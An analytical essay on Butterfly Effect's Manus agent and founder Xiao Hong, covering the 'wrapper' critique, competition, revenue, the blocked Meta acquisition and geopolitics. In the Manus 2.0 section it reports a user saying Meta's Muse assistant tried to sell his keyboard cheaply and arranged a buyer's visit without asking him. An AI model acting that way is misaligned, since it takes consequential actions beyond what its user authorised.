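People have called Butterfly Effect's products wrappers from the beginning. *The Cognitive Edge Behind Manus and Cursor* (2026) disputes this view, but describes it as common on the Chinese internet even after Meta's $2 billion offer. Those who hold it think Manus and Cursor are essentially the same as the many other agents and coding tools, but better marketed.

Xiao had answered the objection in January 2024, more than a year before Manus. Talking about Poe, he said he had told investors that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal." He didn't deny that it was a shell, but argued that people wanted one, and Poe's growth was good evidence of that.

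The objection mixes up two complaints. The first is that making a wrapper takes no skill. Xiao has the stronger argument here, since in March 2025 Manus could do things that the bare models behind it could not. The second is that a wrapper can't last because its suppliers or imitators will take its customers. Making the wrapper well doesn't answer this complaint, and a perfect wrapper may even be copied sooner because it shows everyone what to build.

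Xiao answered the second complaint in an interview that ChinaTalk doesn't date. He said private data from the browser extension, together with contextual information, would help set the company apart, but might not guarantee success. An assistant that knows how someone writes reports, which suppliers they use and what they rejected last month would be inconvenient to replace, and can do better work than one that uses the same model without knowing these things.

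There is little sign that data has become Manus's main defence, and Zhang Tao didn't mention it when he answered the question about protection in July 2025. Manus has since added connections to Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and Notion, but that information belongs to the user and other companies store it, so a rival agent can ask for access too. Google owns Gmail, so it doesn't need to ask a competitor for access.

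Data from the work itself is more promising. Manus introduced "Projects That Learn From Every Task" in May 2026, and a record of someone's corrections over many tasks would be harder to move to another product than a calendar. Xiao's claim still makes sense for such records, but OpenAI and Anthropic can collect them from their own users too.

### Rivals, revenue and Manus 2.0

The early reviews were good enough to show that an independent company could build something model companies hadn't. In Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*, written within a week of the launch, Ball noted that many reports on social media seemed to support the company's claim to outperform other agents, with notable exceptions. Other users reported crashes and factual mistakes. Together, these reports suggest that the product's models were only just good enough, as one would expect from Xiao's timing rule. They don't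 show whether the lead would last.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a direct competitor to Manus, on 17 July 2025, a little over four months after Manus launched. Zhang Tao said the next day that the team had expected something from OpenAI, but nothing so similar. He said they were "really happy" because it meant they had chosen the right direction, and that they had posted a message welcoming OpenAI to the game. His cheerful answer was not surprising, since he was on stage with a host who had just told the audience that Manus performed better. The launch showed that a model company was able and willing to build the same kind of product, so an independent company's place in the market depended on keeping its customers after a model company began competing with it.

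Revenue is the best evidence on this. The usual measure is a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Ji announced the first figure in Singapore on 20 August 2025, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports 90 million annualized revenue* (2025). Manus gave new figures in December, and Sacra, which researches private companies, has published estimates for the end of 2025 and for June 2026.

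| Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $90 million | Company, reported by TechNode |
| 17 December 2025 | Over $125 million, with over $100 million from recurring revenue | Company |
| End of 2025 | $127 million | Sacra's estimate |
| June 2026 | $450 million | Sacra's estimate |

Customers clearly didn't all leave for ChatGPT agent, but Manus's growth may have stalled in the months after OpenAI's launch and picked up again with Manus 1.5, released in mid-October 2025. In December the company said it had grown by more than 20 percent a month since that release. If that applies to total revenue, the run rate in October was about $87 million, slightly less than in August. This is only suggestive, because the figures are rounded and may not measure quite the same thing, but it fits Zhang Tao's idea of having to get ahead again each time.

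Sacra's estimate for June 2026 implies growth of about 23 percent a month over the first half of the year. Manus belonged to Meta for most of that period, so the growth doesn't support Xiao as strongly as it would if Manus had been independent. Meta trains its own models and has an enormous audience. Manus added connections to Instagram and Meta's advertising tools in March, and the two companies only finished separating their operations in June. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the growth came from Meta's help.

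Manus's revenue also came with high running costs, which AI Proem reports were hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Even $200,000 a day comes to $73 million a year, more than half of the December 2025 revenue run rate, and the figure may not include every cost. Even if the new law is right about who makes AI useful, much of the money could still go to the model companies.

By the time Manus 2.0 came out in September 2026, the company was independent again and its once-novel features had become standard. TMTPost's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦* found the main product improved but not surprising enough. It highlighted Manus Studio, a workspace where people can take over a half-finished video or game, change a part and hand it back to the agent. Another addition, Automations, lets a new email or calendar event start a task (Constantin, 2026, *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email,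 phone*). Both additions improve how people work with the agent, which is where Xiao would expect an application company to be good.

TMTPost was more impressed by Cue, the personal assistant app, and compared it with Meta's Muse. Manus can choose between Claude, GPT and other models for a task, whereas TMTPost thought Muse suffered from Meta's weaker in-house model. One user complained that Muse had tried to sell his second-hand keyboard at a steep discount and arranged for the buyer to visit without asking him. This is a good argument for choosing the best model available. But Constantin notes that Muse quickly topped the app store charts, while Cue was still in invitation-only early access.

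The TMTPost article cited Cursor, which also began by relying on outside models, as a warning. OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November 2026 because SpaceX had bought the company. TMTPost asked whether Manus, which has no model of its own, would be next, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell competing agents. The danger is real, but OpenAI had supplied Cursor while it was an independent competitor and objected once it had a new owner. Staying independent may therefore help keep Manus's suppliers willing to sell to it.

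The day after the launch, the company introduced Manus Flex, which lets customers use their own API key in the Manus workspace. An API key is the code that gives software paid access to a model, so these customers pay the model company directly and use Manus for everything around the model. The number of people willing to pay for Manus on those terms would be a much better test of Xiao's remark about the perfect shell than total revenue, which includes the price of the models.

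## Competition, foreign markets and geopolitics

Butterfly Effect also has to worry about large companies other than its suppliers. Xiao thinks the world doesn't work by "linear extrapolation", his term for forecasts that compare the current strengths of existing companies and project the result forward. When he spoke to Zhang, a forecast of this kind would easily have given the market for agents to ByteDance, Tencent or Google, because each had more engineers, money and users than any start-up. He tells founders to become "an important variable in the game", in the English version Buteau gives in *Lessons from Xiao Hong*.

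### Baidu, ByteDance and the missing player

Xiao gives the example of Baidu, China's main search engine. It had the best algorithm engineers, so people concluded that it would win at recommending content, which relies on algorithms to choose articles or videos for people who haven't searched for anything. Then ByteDance entered and succeeded with products such as TikTok.

Both starting points were reasonable, but the conclusion also depended on the unstated premise that the list of competitors would stay the same. It also depended on Baidu putting its best people on recommendations, even though it already had a good business in search.

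Game reasoning means working out how everyone else will respond to a new player's move. 立委 explains this with chess, where a poor player expects one particular reply to each move, while a better player allows for the opponent changing their whole strategy.

Xiao borrows the term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, but he uses it loosely to make two points. The first is that forecasters forget about companies that haven't entered the market yet. You don't need game theory to fix that, since a careful forecaster can compare existing companies and still leave some probability for a newcomer. The second, more interesting point is that existing companies change their behaviour when a newcomer arrives. This is less comforting for founders, because the changes may be aimed at them.

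立委 names Xiao himself and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as new players of this kind. DeepSeek fits well because few people ranking Chinese technology companies by size would have put it near the top, yet after its success in January 2025 other companies hurried to release their own open models.

It is harder to tell whether Manus had become an important variable. OpenAI released a very similar agent four months after Manus launched, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on agents before then and might have done much the same without Manus. Meta's decision to buy the company is better evidence that it had, since Meta had its own models and plenty of engineers.

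### What the argument says about a founder's chances

According to 立委, linear extrapolation leads to the gloomy conclusion that every opportunity belongs to the giants. The Baidu example is enough to refute that conclusion, but it is easy to wrongly infer from it that a particular founder is likely to win.

Suppose 100 start-ups enter a market that one giant dominates, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of overtaking it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, but in a real market too, you could be right to doubt that the giant will keep its lead and still be very wrong to put your savings into any one of the start-ups.

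Xiao's examples don't show this gap because they are all winners. We remember ByteDance because it beat Baidu, and forget the recommendation apps that failed. In agents, newcomers such as the people behind Auto-GPT and BabyAGI changed what others tried to build without winning much themselves.

Xiao could reply that he is talking to people who have already decided to start a company. They know most start-ups fail, and if they believed that giants always win, they would stop looking for the gaps where a small company has a chance. That seems fair as advice to founders, but an investor, or an engineer deciding whether to leave a good job, also needs to know the odds of success.

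立委 reports that Xiao Hong fully expected ByteDance and other large companies to catch up quickly in agents, but thought there would still be room for people who love making applications. By September 2026 the large companies had clearly caught up. *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (华侨网, 2026) reports that Tencent's WorkBuddy and the office versions of Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were all gaining users quickly through the companies' existing products. Tencent is also an investor in Butterfly Effect, so it makes money if Manus does well even though it competes with it.

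If a lead is temporary, it makes sense to use it quickly, and Xiao tells founders who realise they are ahead to be "super aggressive". His own company had trouble following this advice at first, because it was turning customers away when Manus had the most attention and the fewest close rivals. Many observers, including AI Proem, took the Manus invitation codes for a clever publicity trick, but an employee and later Ji explained that the company didn't have the capacity to let everyone in.

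The company then raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million, in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark. The move was aggressive and later made the company's political position more difficult.

Xiao also says that "being yourself is most important, rather than being reactive". This can fit with game reasoning, which focuses on other people's moves, if a founder considers likely responses when choosing a direction but doesn't then copy every product a rival releases. For example, AI Proem reports that Ji said plenty of teams were trying to become "China's Cursor" and that Manus wanted to work on something new. It is hard to know whether a rival's success is a distraction or evidence of what customers want. Xiao himself reacted well to Poe's growth by adding all the major models to Monica.

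### The case for selling abroad

Xiao chose foreign consumers because he thought they were a larger and commercially better market, while China "seemed a bit more challenging". ChinaTalk translated the remark without dating it, but it matches what the company did. Monica's website was available in Russian, Persian, Thai, Hindi and many other languages, with no mention that the company was based in China.

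The market outside China is larger, but a founder needs to know how much of it they can win and whether the customers will pay. Ji, who sold software as a teenager, told Zhang that Chinese users back then didn't pay partly because they had no easy way to, with no credit cards, Alipay or WeChat Pay. That obstacle was long gone by 2025, but the Manus team still aimed at Western "prosumers", people who buy tools for their own work and are willing to pay well for them. Ji also regarded these customers as tastemakers, and going viral in China was never the goal.

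None of the founders had lived abroad for long when the company started. Xiao jokes that their English peaked in high school, and that he would have picked a founder who had lived in the United States over himself. He went ahead because he believed that "the market itself will provide the tuition fees for founders to learn", meaning that foreign customers would pay enough to cover the cost of the founders' mistakes.

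Learning about foreign markets by entering them worked for Butterfly Effect, which had income from Monica to support it, but it wouldn't work for a company that ran out of money early on. Still, Xiao seems right that a lack of foreign experience is a poor reason to stay at home, since most people can only get that experience by going abroad.

Xiao wants other Chinese founders to do the same, and to compete globally rather than only in markets they already know. He argues that countries are becoming more isolationist but each wants the others to stay open, so every government hopes its own entrepreneurs will expand abroad.

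That observation is clever but incomplete. A government that encourages its companies to sell abroad usually expects them to remain domestic companies. It may view a team differently if that team moves its headquarters, closes its service at home and sells itself to a foreign buyer.

### Geopolitics as an input

Xiao acknowledged that politics could get in the way. He said geopolitics was one of many things a founder can't control, so "you can only treat it as an input". That is, a founder has to plan around it, as a farmer plans around the weather. Xiao connected this with the Buddhist ideas of greed, which is attachment to favourable circumstances, and anger, which is dissatisfaction with unfavourable ones.

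Much of this is about where to focus one's effort and how to stay calm, and it is hard to fault as advice. Xiao ended the conversation by quoting Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said that "Basically nothing" would surprise him in the next few years, though most people would have been surprised by what happened to Xiao in the eighteen months after the interview.

The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. DoNews's running list of headlines on *Manus* dates the first reports of the move and of large layoffs to 9 July. By 11 July the company had emptied its Chinese social media accounts, its website showed visitors from China a notice that the service was unavailable in their region, and only about a dozen people still worked in the Beijing office.

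AI Proem writes that the company saw the move as a necessity. American controls on advanced chips limited what any AI company with Chinese ties could do, and Benchmark's investment drew extra scrutiny from Washington. When the rules changed, the company moved somewhere with better ones, as you would expect from someone who treats politics as an input to decisions.

Meta announced its purchase of Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025. It said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop its services and operations in China. Xiao was expected to report to Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan. AI Proem suggested that the deal might be the symbolic start of a "re-coupling" between China and the United States in AI.

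The Chinese government had not yet acted. By 7 January 2026, DoNews had carried reports that Chinese officials were examining whether the relocation and sale had violated technology export controls. The commerce ministry said the next day that it supported lawful cross-border cooperation and would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese law.

The authorities also temporarily barred Xiao and Ji from leaving the country. On 27 April the office in China's main economic planning agency that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. State media accused Manus of 洗澡式出海, roughly "taking a bath to go overseas", meaning it had washed off its Chinese origins to escape Chinese regulators. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (Liu 2026, Lianhe Zaobao) gives the fullest account of the order and its aftermath.

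### Governments as players

Beijing's order was a response to what Manus and Meta did. Calling geopolitics an input, like the weather, leaves out how players respond to each other, which Xiao says other people overlook when they forecast that Baidu will win. By his own game reasoning, he should have counted the Chinese government as a player.

He could have considered the precedent Beijing would set by letting the sale go through. Any Chinese team with a good AI product could then move to Singapore, close its service at home and sell to an American company. Officials therefore had a reason to stop the deal even if they cared little about Manus itself. This explanation fits what a person close to the transaction told Lianhe Zaobao, that the handling of the deal could serve as a model for regulating other Chinese multinationals, especially AI companies.

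Xiao tells founders to think about how ByteDance will respond rather than treat it as an input, even though they can't control competitors either. The same advice would apply to a government, although its response is harder to predict and it can stop a founder from travelling.

It's less clear that better reasoning would have led him to a better choice. Staying in Beijing would have left the company under the American restrictions, and refusing Benchmark's money would have made it harder to grow when growth mattered most. Seeking the Chinese government's approval before closing the sale looks like the safest alternative, but the government might have refused. Xiao may also have seen the risk and decided that $2 billion was worth it.

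Later events were more favourable to Xiao. In May the founders were reportedly considering raising about $1 billion to buy the company back, possibly turning it into a joint venture and listing it in Hong Kong. Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus by 11 June. The August announcement that Manus would become independent again left the original team in charge. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) attributes the move directly to the Chinese ban.

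According to Lianhe Zaobao's source, Meta had already paid the original investors when it bought Manus. After the order, Tencent, Sequoia China and others raised new funds and bought the shares back from Meta. They then helped arrange a further round, and on 8 October Butterfly Effect announced it had raised more than $500 million, all of it new money for the company. The Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG led the round, which valued the company at $4 billion.

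When the round had only been reported, TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* pointed out that $4 billion is twice what Meta paid. That slightly overstates the gain, because the $4 billion includes the new cash. Without it, investors valued the business at about $3.5 billion, 75 percent more than a price of $2 billion. This is still a remarkable result for a company that had lost its buyer less than six months earlier.

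The source called it a win for all sides, as would be expected of someone close to the deal. But Xiao and Ji had spent part of the year unable to travel, and the company had changed owners twice while its rivals were building agents. The company also owed some of its recovery to things Xiao didn't control, including Chinese investors' enthusiasm for AI.

Events support Xiao's claim that a founder can't control geopolitics, since even Meta couldn't, with far more money and lawyers. They also support his advice to keep working on what you can control, because investors probably wouldn't have paid $500 million for a share in a product that people had stopped using. But they count against the idea that politics is a market condition already fixed before a founder acts.

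### Back in Beijing, still selling abroad

*Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes the company's attempt to capture opportunities outside China as a failure. That is too harsh on Xiao's commercial argument. Manus failed to become a foreign company, but it did find customers abroad. It had withdrawn from China in July 2025, so the rapid revenue growth that followed came from foreign customers.

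Butterfly Effect is now trying to do both. Its overseas headquarters remain in Singapore, where Xiao was when Manus 2.0, a version for users abroad, came out on 28 September. But all 17 jobs it advertised with the October financing were in Beijing, where it had stopped hiring fifteen months earlier. *Manus更新版本，发布智能助手Cue，并招募团队着手面向国内市场开发产品* (可, 2026) reported that the company was working with Chinese model companies and assembling a team to build a product for China.

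The journalist Jing Yang, who runs The Information's Asia bureau, doubts that this kind of arrangement can work. In Analyse Asia's *The Real Reason Chinese AI Startups Are Going Global with Jing Yang*, she says TikTok and Shein show that a company can't serve the Chinese and foreign markets at once. But ByteDance makes money in both, with Douyin at home and TikTok abroad, so her claim is too strong if it is only about sales. It is more convincing if it is about trust, since each government can treat a company's business in the other country as a reason for suspicion.

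Separate products solve some practical problems. ChinaTalk noted in March 2025 that using Claude would make it illegal for Manus to operate in China, and a Chinese version built on Chinese models avoids this. But separate products don't change who owns the company, and Chinese investors now hold most of the power in it. An American customer might reasonably hesitate before giving a Chinese-owned agent access to their email and wallet. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor after a change of owner suggests suppliers may care about ownership too.

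Xiao has said little in public about any of this. In his Jike post of 29 September, reported by Bianews, he wrote that Manus was already doing well abroad, that the company was preparing a version for China, and that he hoped to find partners there. After the financing he wrote about recruitment, saying that more than a thousand CVs had arrived within a day of the Manus 2.0 launch. No later statement has surfaced in which he discusses geopolitics as an input again, or explains why a home market he once found too challenging is worth entering now that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all have their own agents.
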